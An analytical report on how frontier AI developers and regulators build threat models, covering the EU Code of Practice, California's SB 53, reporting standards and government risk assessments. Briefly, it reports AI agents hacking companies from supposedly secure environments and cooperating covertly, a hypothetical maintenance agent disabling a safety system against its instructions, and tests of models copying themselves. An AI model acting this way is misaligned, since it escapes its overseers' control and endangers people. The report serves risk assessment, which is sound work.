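Anthropic summarised the activity of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched the summaries to ATT&CK's techniques. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* concludes that ATT&CK does not fully capture what makes these attackers dangerous. Technical skill used to separate high-risk attackers from low-risk ones, but Anthropic found that the ability to orchestrate an attack now matters more.

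A list of techniques does not show this well. Someone who works through ten known techniques by hand in a month would have the same list as someone who has an AI agent run those ten against fifty targets overnight. The 832 accounts are only those that Anthropic caught, so they may not be typical. Still, adding entries to the catalogue would not solve the problem, because the problem lies in its format.

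### From an entry to a threat model

Two examples show how much work remains after a developer looks up an entry. The repository's subdomain for cyberattacks includes the use of AI to write "cheaper, more effective malware". The ATLAS technique for supply-chain attacks covers tampering with the hardware, data, software or models that others use to build AI systems, according to a copy kept by MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information. The table applies the first entry to the ransom gang and the second to an attacker who plants a tampered model in the hospital's scan reader.

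| Part of the threat model | Repository entry on cyberattacks | ATLAS entry on supply chains |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A human acting on purpose. Add the gang's skills, money and time. | An unnamed adversary. Add the same details. |
| Steps | None. Add entry, spread, disabling of records and ransom demand. | One. Add how the model reaches the hospital and what triggers the false readings. |
| Capability | Writing malware. Add the ability needed where such gangs now get stuck. | None for the attacker's own AI. Add, for example, help with hiding the tampering. |
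| Outcome | Mass harm, unspecified. Add two weeks without records at three hospitals. | None. Add the number of missed tumours. |
| Risk baseline | None. Add the tools of 2021, or today's. | None. Add the same. |
| Likelihood | None. Add attempts per year and chances of success. | A grade for evidence. Add how often anyone tries it, and how often it works. |

ATLAS describes more of the attack than the repository does, and its other techniques could fill in several of the missing steps. The repository is better for noticing when a company's plans omit a whole kind of harm. Neither contains a baseline, because a baseline belongs to the assessment of a particular model. Estimating capability and likelihood is harder and requires experts or experiments. This is probably most of the work in threat modelling, so a shared vocabulary saves only a small part of it.

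### A scale for describing attackers

Both entries also barely describe the attacker, as do many frontier frameworks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a 2026 master's project at Tsinghua University, surveyed the twelve published frameworks in April of that year. Cohere, Nvidia and the Korean company NAVER described no attacker for either weapons or cyberattacks. Magic, an American start-up, gave one of the fullest descriptions: someone with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million for computing.

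The project describes an attacker by six attributes, which are divided into 29 tiers in total. Money, for example, runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and organisation from a lone individual to an institution of a hundred people or more. An assessor picks one tier, or a range of tiers, for each attribute. The tiers allow 12,500 profiles, so the taxonomy is a set of scales rather than a list of typical attackers.

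The attributes come from earlier work on terrorism, weapons and hacking, including RAND's ranking of attackers. The project based the tiers for four of the attributes mainly on existing theories, such as a model of how people acquire skills, and the tiers for money and time on data. In a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000, the top of the second tier for money. The time tiers have a weaker basis. For physical attacks they rely on how long American terrorists spent planning, and for cyberattacks on how long intruders stayed in a network before anyone noticed, a median of 14 days in 2025. The project acknowledges that these are different phases of an attack. A developer who gave simulated hackers two weeks because of the 14-day median would leave out all the time hackers spend preparing before they break in.

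The evidence that the taxonomy works is slight so far. Its author judged it against thirteen conditions for a good taxonomy and applied it to two invented attackers, a radicalised microbiology graduate working alone and a criminal gang of five. The examples do show how details about an attacker change what a test should measure. Because the graduate already knows the science, a test should use trained biologists and measure how much a model helps them with planning. The gang knows little about its targets, so a test should measure how quickly a model can teach it.

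However, three of the twelve scores in these examples look too high under the project's own definitions. The graduate has little experience of AI beyond consumer chatbots but is placed in the tier for people who run their own models. The gang's "intermediate" skill with AI is scored as "advanced". Its rented equipment counts as "dedicated" infrastructure, although that tier is for attackers who own and control what they use. If the project's own examples contain scoring errors, other assessors will probably disagree about how to score attackers. A sensible next step would be to give several people the same descriptions and compare their scores.

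Filling in the scales can still expose a gap. "Technical sophistication" here means skill with AI models, so the hospital gang's ability to run attack tools counts as knowledge of the field. The description of the gang leaves unclear whether its members can only prompt a chatbot or can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards. The answer could determine whether it is safe to release a model with open weights, which anyone can download and the developer can't recall.

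Like a common template, the taxonomy would make developers' disagreements visible without settling them. The project uses ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct to show the problems of not having a common taxonomy. Six rating agencies often contradicted one another, and researchers had to construct a common taxonomy afterwards to find out why. Differences in what the agencies chose to rate explained 38% of the divergence. That is a good argument for shared categories, but most of the disagreement had other causes and could persist even with them.

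### Use by frontier developers

There is some evidence, mostly from cybersecurity, that frontier developers use shared vocabularies. Microsoft helped to expand ATLAS, and Anthropic used ATT&CK to sort its banned accounts. Google referred to RAND's ranking in its September 2025 framework when discussing who might steal its models. In these cases the companies used the vocabulary to describe attacks on AI systems or past misuse. None of these cases shows a developer using a catalogue entry to set a capability threshold or design a test.

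The MIT taxonomy has a clearer role in organising public information. The AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms, uses it to label incidents, though software assigns the labels. ATLAS has attracted interest among ordinary software teams. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a formality, and it suggests ATLAS as an aid to threat modelling. This is a practitioner's impression rather than a measured result, but a shared vocabulary could plausibly help in this way.

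### Counting risks and ranking them

The number of entries in a list is a poor guide to their importance. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the repository's second version added about 300 entries from 13 documents, and the third added about 600 from only nine. The third version added more because its source documents divided their subject more finely, not because anyone had discovered twice as many dangers. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository does not capture how likely or severe a risk is, or how risks affect one another.

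*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Veeramony and colleagues, 2026) ranks the 24 subdomains separately, based on the judgments of 272 experts over several rounds. The MIT AI Risk Initiative summarises the results in *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. They gave 18 of the subdomains at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, if organisations carried on as before. They still put the chance above 10% for five subdomains if organisations took cost-effective countermeasures.

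The survey improves on counting, and governments can use it to decide where to look first. It is less useful to a developer choosing what to test. It gives a single estimate for weapons and cyberattacks together, so a developer can't use the ranking to decide whether to spend the next month testing for ransomware attacks on hospitals or for pathogen risks. Competition between developers also ranks near the top, but no test of a single model can measure it. Estimates for specific scenarios would help more, but experts would have to judge hundreds of them.

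The other difficulty is that a list drawn from the literature inherits the literature's gaps. Because a few authors discuss interacting AI systems, the repository can reveal that most ignore them, but it cannot reveal a danger that none of the 74 documents mentions. The selection rules add to the problem by excluding documents that are not in English or that cover only one category of risk. A new kind of attack described in a detailed study might therefore not enter the repository until a broader survey includes it. The maintainers apply the single-category rule with some flexibility, though, and their latest update included papers on robots and on AI systems that do scientific research.

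They also have ways of finding what they missed. Anyone can suggest a document through a public form, and the team reviews suggestions twice a year. Between March and December 2025 it received 78 and accepted 9. Some of the accepted documents are based on events rather than other people's lists, including one that analyses 499 reported incidents. For harms that have already occurred, the MIT AI Risk Initiative directs users to a separate incident tracker. Incidents are a good way to find risks that authors have neglected, but they can't reveal catastrophes that have never happened, which are the main concern of frontier frameworks.

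## Common templates in the EU Code of Practice, California law and reporting standards

Developers can ignore the MIT repository and ATLAS, but they have less choice about two recent sets of rules, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and California's SB 53. Both name threats that companies must consider, but the companies still write the threat models themselves. The rules therefore work roughly as common templates, though with fewer and less specific fields than a full threat model needs.

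The European Commission published the Code in July 2025. Independent experts wrote it to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025) reproduces the full text on an unofficial website. The Safety and Security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The chapter's lead authors wrote it with 5 to 15 companies in mind, and they warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years.

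### From four named risks to a Model Report

Every signatory with such a model must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents enabled by the model; loss of control over the model; large and sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. This list goes further than many companies did on their own, since METR found that fewer company frameworks covered manipulation than biological weapons or cyberattacks. Signatories must also search for other systemic risks, using examples that range from infrastructure damage to concentration of power.

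The company then develops scenarios for each risk. The Code covers this duty in a single sentence, which lets the company decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, as long as the number and detail are "appropriate". For cyberattacks, one company could submit only the ransom gang that attacks three hospitals, while another submits thirty scenarios that include state hackers. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, could object that one scenario is too few, but the company could not know that in advance.

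Next, the company models each risk by specifying the pathways that lead to harm. According to the glossary, people often call this threat modelling, but the drafters avoided the term because it has a narrower meaning in cybersecurity. The company must use state-of-the-art methods, build on its scenarios and take account of evidence such as past incidents, expert interviews and tests of the model.

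A company must also estimate how likely and severe the harm is, but it can choose the format. One company might rate the hospital attack "unlikely, high impact". Another might give it a 5–10% chance per year and damage of €20–40 million. Both would comply, and nobody could tell from the answers which company sees the greater risk.

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company sets "risk tiers", which are the Code's version of capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the current model can do. The Code doesn't set the tiers' levels or the baseline for comparing risk. For example, it describes cyber risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers, but doesn't specify whether that means compared with the tools of 2021 or today's.

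All this goes into a Model Report, which the company normally sends to the AI Office by the time it places the model on the market. The report must include:

- the reasons why the company considers the risks acceptable, and foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- the results of its risk modelling, its estimates, and its assumptions about how people will use the model;
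- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities;
- all test results that matter for understanding the risks, with an account of how the company ran and scored the tests;
- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

The conditions in the first item may be the most useful for judging a threat model. A company might write, for instance, that its reasoning fails if gangs that attack hospitals learn to reach backups it assumed were safe. The AI Office could then check that assumption against new incidents. Outsiders mostly could not, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

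The scenarios also affect how much work a company must do later. It can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and so avoid some duties, if it foresees no materially different scenario. This slightly rewards vague scenarios, because a company whose only cyber scenario is "criminals attack critical services" will seldom find a new one that differs materially. But the new model must also score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, so a vague scenario alone will not exempt a much stronger model from those duties.

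The Code describes one kind of attacker precisely. Companies must protect their models from theft by groups comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. These groups have major attack infrastructure but no prior access to the company. This description covers most of the attributes in the Tsinghua taxonomy of attackers. The Code has no such description of the people who might misuse a model. The case for one is at least as strong, because a gang that attacks hospitals can choose whichever company's model serves it best, so every company faces the same gang.

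### Signatures, enforcement and guidance

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Of the twelve companies whose frameworks METR surveyed, seven have signed the Code or that chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have not signed.

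Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company may withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But the AI Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from the research institute GovAI, notes that the Code also informs how the Commission judges companies that choose another way to comply. Meta can therefore decline to sign, but it may still have to show that its approach is about as good as the Code's.

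The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for companies whose models carry systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler interprets the requests as a sign that the Office expects companies to have their documents ready.

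In November the Commission went back to OpenAI and Anthropic with questions about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessment in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes these questions and an open letter from three civil society groups, who complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims, such as those about test results. Threat models need a different kind of check, because a company can describe one scenario accurately and omit a more dangerous one. Asking about real incidents is a good way to find such omissions, but only after something has gone wrong.

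The Commission has not yet followed the Code with a standard form for scenarios or risk models, though it has written forms for other purposes. The Code's transparency chapter contains one for documenting a model, and MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* reports on another. The Commission is also consulting on a template for assessing effects on fundamental rights, which some organisations that use high-risk AI systems will have to fill in. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist, but for who inside a company should be responsible for managing risk.

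GovAI found that companies' biological evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, and it recommended a standardized format for reporting biological uplift. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* suggests a standardized summary of evaluations in every Model Report. Either would take fairly little work to introduce, since companies must already supply most of the information.

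Signatories coordinate partly through the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that signatories at the third meeting discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios and whether to combine companies' forecasts into an industry view. In July 2026 the Taskforce discussed the clauses that let a company relax its rules when a competitor releases a dangerous model. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports the AI Office's position that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. This position limits one use of a moving baseline but doesn't settle which baseline to use for tests.

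The AI Office is also preparing its own scenarios. The European Commission's *Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, a call for bids, asks contractors to hold workshops with the Office on each of the Code's four risks and on "sociotechnical" risks. The workshops are to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds for each risk. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI won the part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to SecureBio (2026), one of its members. GovAI and SaferAI are also members. The results are meant to inform further evaluations, and they would let the Office compare a company's scenarios with its own. If the Office then required every company to assess its models against the Office's scenarios, those would become reference scenarios.

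In the meantime, companies can copy an unofficial example. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model document for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the Code and secondarily on sources such as SB 53. METR placed it in the public domain and marked which passages come from which source. It warned that it does not believe the document is state-of-the-art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. The danger is that several companies short of staff adopt its illustrative thresholds anyway and end up sharing thresholds that nobody recommended.

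### California's minimum list of threats

SB 53, which California passed in September 2025, uses a definition to do what the Code does with its list of four risks. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

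- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill makes clear that a catastrophic risk requires both the harm and a pathway. Some summaries blur this structure. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for example, lists the harm and the three pathways as if any one of them were enough. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarises the definition's exceptions as risks from publicly accessible information, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

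The main duties in California's law fall on large frontier developers, which Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Such a company must write, follow and publish a frontier framework. According to CalMatters, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The law's definition of catastrophic risk sets a minimum list of threats, to which a company may add, so a company cannot leave loss of control out of its framework because it finds the idea far-fetched.

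The following invented cases show how far the Californian list and the EU's overlap.

| Event | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals direct an AI agent step by step against three hospitals and cause $30 million in damage | Cyber offence, if the attack counts as large and sophisticated | No. People direct the attack, and the damage is too small |
| State hackers direct an agent step by step against a power grid and cause $2 billion in damage | Cyber offence | Probably not, because people direct the attack |
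| An agent carries out the same attack on the grid after a single instruction | Cyber offence | Yes, unless one instruction counts as meaningful oversight |
| A hospital's maintenance agent disables a protective system against its instructions, and 60 patients suffer serious injuries | Probably loss of control | Probably, as evasion of its user's control |
| A novice follows a model's expert-level advice and releases a pathogen that kills 100 people | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Yes |
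| A model persuades millions of people to refuse a vaccine, and hundreds die | Harmful manipulation | No pathway fits |

The second row shows the most important gap. In biology, SB 53 covers models that help people do harm, but in cybersecurity it covers only models that act largely on their own. A company that tested only for the risks SB 53 covers could overlook non-expert uplift, which is central to the cyber thresholds of the Frontier Model Forum's members. As AI agents do more of each attack, more cases will move from the second row to the third, and companies will have to decide how much supervision is "meaningful".

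The Forum's severity threshold, tens of billions of dollars in damage, is at least ten times higher than SB 53's. An attack that caused $3 billion in damage would meet the law's threshold but not the Forum's.

SB 53 leaves the rest of the threat model to the company, including the attackers, steps, baseline and probabilities. The company is also the first to judge whether a risk is "foreseeable and material". Companies could come to treat a minimum list as complete and stop looking beyond it. OpenAI, at least, has kept its own Preparedness Framework alongside the document it wrote for regulators.

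### STREAM and the evidence behind a test

McCaslin and colleagues' *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) covers how companies report individual tests, whereas the rules above cover the whole assessment. It sets out 28 criteria in six categories for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. The standard exists because published reports often contain too little information for outsiders to judge the quality of such tests. Developers can use it as a checklist when writing reports, and others can use it to assess those reports.

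STREAM's first category links each test to a threat model. A report should explain which ability the test measures, which threat that ability would serve, and what scores would be concerning or reassuring. It should also show a sample question. Other categories cover how testers scored the answers, how hard they tried to bring out the model's full ability, and how people performed on the same test. If a company reports that its model answered 70% of questions about growing viruses correctly, a reader who follows STREAM would check whether the report says what kind of attacker needs this knowledge and how human experts scored.

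McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies on STREAM. The proposal therefore has some industry support, but companies have not formally agreed to follow it. McCaslin and colleagues also wrote "gold standard" examples of good reporting, which may be more useful to a busy company than the criteria themselves. They expect to revise the standard as testing methods improve.

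*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the STREAM criteria to three reports from spring 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each report contained useful details that the other two lacked. All three were weak on examples of test questions and on the exact conditions under which testers drew out the model's abilities. The reports predate STREAM, so the comparison cannot show whether the standard has changed anything. Companies could improve their reports by copying one another, as with the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored.

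STREAM's criteria cover only whether a company explains its threat model, not whether the threat model is sound. A report could meet every criterion with a test focused on complete beginners, even if trained biologists were the greater danger. But readers would know which attacker the company had in mind and could object.

### The OECD's questionnaire

The broadest of these templates is the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It consists of structured questions about how a company manages AI, including how it assesses risks, reports incidents and shares information. The questions follow the 11 actions in a voluntary code of conduct from the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023. The OECD launched the framework in February 2025, partly to make companies' reports comparable.

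OECD's *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future* lists 13 companies that promised to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the telecommunications companies KDDI and NTT, and the online retailer Rakuten. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, reports that the first batch of answers, published in April 2025, came from 19 companies. The first round eventually produced 25 reports.

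Such a wide membership makes comparison harder. Anthropic has to consider whether its models could help someone build a weapon, while a retailer that uses AI to recommend products faces quite different risks. Both can answer the same question by describing a sound process for assessing risk, and a reader would learn little about whether they have considered the same dangers. Questions about practices suit the OECD's aim of spreading good management, but they don't require a company to describe even one scenario.

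The Japanese ministry reports that participants found the exercise useful inside their own organisations, but this doesn't show that readers can compare the answers. The OECD announced a shorter second version of its *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* in March 2026 and has since revised the questions after a pilot.

### Formal standards

Signatories of the Code may be able to rely on international standards where these cover its provisions, and SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. But existing standards offer little help with threat models for frontier AI, because most of them cover how organisations should manage risk in general.

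ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management and ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems in 2023. Both list features that can make an AI system dangerous, such as a lack of transparency or a high level of automation, but these lists don't describe who might cause which harm. ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, comes closer to a scenario format, with an example template for recording how people might use or misuse an AI system and whom this would affect. But the standard was written with particular applications in mind, such as software that screens job applicants, and its template has no fields for an attacker's resources or a risk baseline.

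The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act and missed their original deadline in 2025. The Commission asked them for standards on high-risk systems, which the Act covers separately from general-purpose models. Once there is a European standard for general-purpose models, the Act would let companies use it instead of the Code.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a profile of generative AI in 2024 that lists twelve risks, including attacks on computer systems and access to information about weapons. It recommends actions for each risk but contains no scenarios. NIST's draft guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, advises developers to write profiles of the threats they expect.

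### Comparing two developers' answers

OpenAI and Google have both signed the Code, and their published policies offer a small test of whether a common field produces comparable answers. As the risk baseline for biological and chemical threats, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 and Google uses a world without generative AI. These baselines are nearly the same, because few people used generative AI before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so a reader can compare the two companies' results on this point fairly easily.

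The thresholds for cyberattacks are much harder to compare. As of January 2026, OpenAI's "High" level depended mainly on a model's capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws automatically, while Google's threshold also depended on how much real-world harm would follow.

Suppose OpenAI and Google each have a model that finds and exploits serious flaws automatically. OpenAI's model crosses its threshold at once, but Google must first estimate how many more attacks will follow. If Google expects three a year at $30 million each, the added harm is $90 million, and the model may well stay below the threshold. If it expects 500 a year, the added harm is $15 billion, and the model probably crosses. Two equally dangerous models can therefore receive different labels, even though both companies answer the same question honestly.

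A better template would split the field into separate entries for the model's ability, the attacker it helps, the expected number of additional attacks and the test that supports each answer. OpenAI would then have to estimate the number of attacks, and Google would have to name the ability that concerns it. They could still disagree about whether the right number is 3 or 500, but readers would be able to see that disagreement.

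Insisting on the Code's rule that tiers must be measurable would also help. In METR's example framework, the cyber tier begins when a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Any company could run such a test and publish a comparable result. However, the test measures what a model can do alone, so it could miss a model that is mediocre by itself but very good at guiding a criminal through a hospital's network. METR suggests that developers add tiers for that kind of help, which are harder to measure because they require tests with people.

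## Government risk assessments as baselines for developers

The EU and California tell developers which threats to consider but leave the companies to describe them. Governments know more about some of these threats than companies do. Intelligence agencies follow foreign hacking groups for years, whereas a developer mostly sees what people do with its own models. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a set of recommendations for US national security agencies, calls for more intelligence on how adversaries build and use frontier AI. It also recommends that the National Security Agency extend its existing industry partnerships to frontier developers and help them detect threats.

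Governments can also share some of their secret knowledge about weapons without publishing it. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had built a classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons. The classifier separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The agency could contribute its judgement of what is dangerous without explaining the physics.

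Finally, governments have a public mandate to decide which risks are acceptable. A developer can estimate how likely its model is to help a gang shut down three hospitals, but the patients never authorized it to decide whether that risk is worth taking. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders to let the government rather than AI companies set binding safety standards. But governments have been slow to use this authority. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's approach to frontier AI, and the first is the need to define the harms and acceptable risks.

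Official documents can inform a threat model by assessing what attackers are doing, measuring what AI models can do, or advising developers on method.

### What attackers are doing

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, publishes forecasts of how AI will change cyberattacks. Its May 2025 forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, combines classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources. It covers break-ins to computer systems but not other uses of AI, such as influence campaigns.

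The NCSC thinks it highly likely that skilled criminals will work around the safeguards of available AI models and sell the resulting tools as a service, helping beginners, hackers for hire and activists. This would change the hospital threat model a good deal, because the gang might rent such a tool and never open an account with an AI company. A developer that tests how far a beginner gets with its chatbot would miss this route, and checking the gang's identity would not block it. The developer would have to catch the reseller, who is more skilled than the attackers described in most cyber thresholds.

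The assessment also suggests a different bottleneck from the one several developers' thresholds emphasize, which is the discovery of unknown flaws. The NCSC expects AI to help skilled attackers find such flaws, but it is more certain that AI will help people exploit flaws that are already public. The time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks has shrunk to days, and the NCSC thinks AI will almost certainly shorten it further. A gang attacking a hospital that takes three weeks to install a security fix doesn't need a model that can find new flaws.

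The NCSC states its judgements in terms that the British government defines as probability ranges: "unlikely" means roughly 25–35%, "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" at least 95%. This is more specific than what the twelve developers' frameworks offered. But most of the NCSC's probabilities concern trends, such as whether criminals will use AI more by 2027. Someone modelling the hospital attack must still estimate how often a gang that gets into the network spreads through it.

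The NCSC judged it unlikely that anyone would develop fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 and expected skilled people to stay involved, a forecast that has held up poorly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments.

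Events with a 25–35% chance happen fairly often, so the estimate may have been reasonable, and the NCSC did warn that technical surprise was likely. Still, a developer that dropped the scenario because it was rated "unlikely" would have made a serious mistake. A bigger problem is that the attackers in the NCSC's assessment are all people, groups or states that use AI, which leaves out agents that attack without a human attacker behind them. A developer that took its list of actors from the NCSC would have left them out too.

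### What AI models can do

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, summarises two years of tests on more than 30 frontier systems released up to October 2025.

For cyberattacks, the institute sorts tasks into four levels of difficulty, from novice to expert. In early 2024 models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks on average, and by 2025 they completed half. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete tasks requiring more than ten years of experience. It tracks the length of tasks that models can complete without help in half of attempts, measured by the time a human expert would need. That length grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months.

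A developer could compare such a trend with its own thresholds. The cyber tier in METR's example framework begins at eight hours on a similar measure. Going from one hour in mid-2025 to eight hours takes three doublings, so at this pace models would reach the tier about 24 months later. They could reach it sooner, because the institute treats eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time. The institute also warns readers not to take the report as a forecast. The calculation is still useful for planning, because a company needs its safeguards ready before a model crosses the threshold.

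The biology tests come closer to a threat model because they involve people. The institute had non-experts write laboratory instructions for viral recovery, a way of obtaining live virus, using either frontier models or only the internet. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). A ratio of odds sounds larger than the same difference in percentages. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% of the model group did.

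This study clearly defines its actor, task and risk baseline, which is the internet without AI. It measures uplift for the kind of novice described in the Frontier Model Forum's biological threshold. However, it covers only the writing of instructions. The institute confirmed in a laboratory that selected AI-written instructions were feasible, which shows that they were sound but not that a beginner could carry them out.

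The institute also tested whether AI systems could copy themselves to other computers, one of the abilities they would need to evade human control. Success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though the institute had no evidence of models trying this spontaneously. In these tests the institute treated the AI system as a possible attacker, which the NCSC did not do in its assessment. A developer that read both documents would therefore have had a more complete list of actors than one that read only the NCSC's.

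The report can also help developers choose a baseline. Citing external data, the institute says open-source models are four to eight months behind proprietary ones. Withholding a dangerous model therefore delays public access to a similar one by roughly that long. Companies that measure their models against today's tools should account for this delay, as should the hospitals that have to prepare during it.

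The report has limits as a common baseline. It shows broad trends and doesn't compare particular models or developers. The institute withholds details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse and developed its biology and chemistry questions privately, so a company can't run the same tests on its own model and compare the results. The company would have to let the institute test the model, as several companies do before release.

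### Advice on method and international summaries

The main American guidance on threat modelling is NIST AI 800-1, which covers the misuse of general-purpose AI models. NIST published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. The guidance recommends that developers list threat profiles, which describe who might misuse a model and how, and judge the impact of each. It also recommends that, before training a model, developers estimate whether it will have the abilities these people would need. The second draft added advice on biological, chemical and cyber risks and put more weight on what a model adds to existing tools.

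A company that followed this advice would have to write a threat profile something like the hospital gang example, but NIST, like the Frontier Model Forum, lets the company choose which threats to profile. The best feature of the advice may be that it has companies write these profiles before training, which makes them less likely to choose, consciously or not, the threats that the finished model happens to handle well.

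The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) is part of a series of scientific evidence reviews chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its advisory panel has members from 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD. According to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025), the update found that sophisticated attackers can often get past current defences. A developer whose threat model assumes that safeguards will hold should justify that assumption in light of this finding.

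The panel gives only technical feedback, and the report endorses no policy. This probably helps governments with conflicting interests to take part, but it also means that the report is not an agreement among 30 countries about which harms are unacceptable. It is therefore a poor source for a threat model's thresholds, although it is a good source for the model's assumptions.

China has an official framework, the National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which succeeds versions from 2024 and 2025. The committee, which sets national cybersecurity standards, wrote it with research institutes and companies under the guidance of China's internet regulator. The framework divides risks into those inherent in AI technology, those that arise from its use, and secondary risks, and matches each group with technical countermeasures. Its preface warns that AI is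 making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale. It also calls for vigilance about whether self-improving AI could move beyond human prediction and control.

These concerns overlap considerably with those in Western frameworks. The Chinese document is mainly a risk taxonomy with countermeasures. It also has an appendix on grading risks and a longer one on managing AI agents, where any Chinese counterpart to the hospital's maintenance agent would most likely appear.

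The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, came closer to threat modelling in July 2025 with a framework co-written with the consultancy Concordia AI. The framework analyses each risk by the setting in which a model is deployed, the source of the threat and the capabilities that would make the harm possible. These categories correspond fairly well to the target, actor and capability in a common template, so Chinese and American developers could probably use the same template.

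### Fifty deaths or a thousand

Governments have a stronger claim to decide how much harm counts as severe than to decide any other part of a threat model. The UK's National Risk Register, which describes emergencies that could strike the country, offers one possible answer. It gives a reasonable worst-case scenario for each emergency and rates the impact on a five-point scale. The top level, "catastrophic", begins at more than 1,000 deaths or economic costs of tens of billions of pounds.

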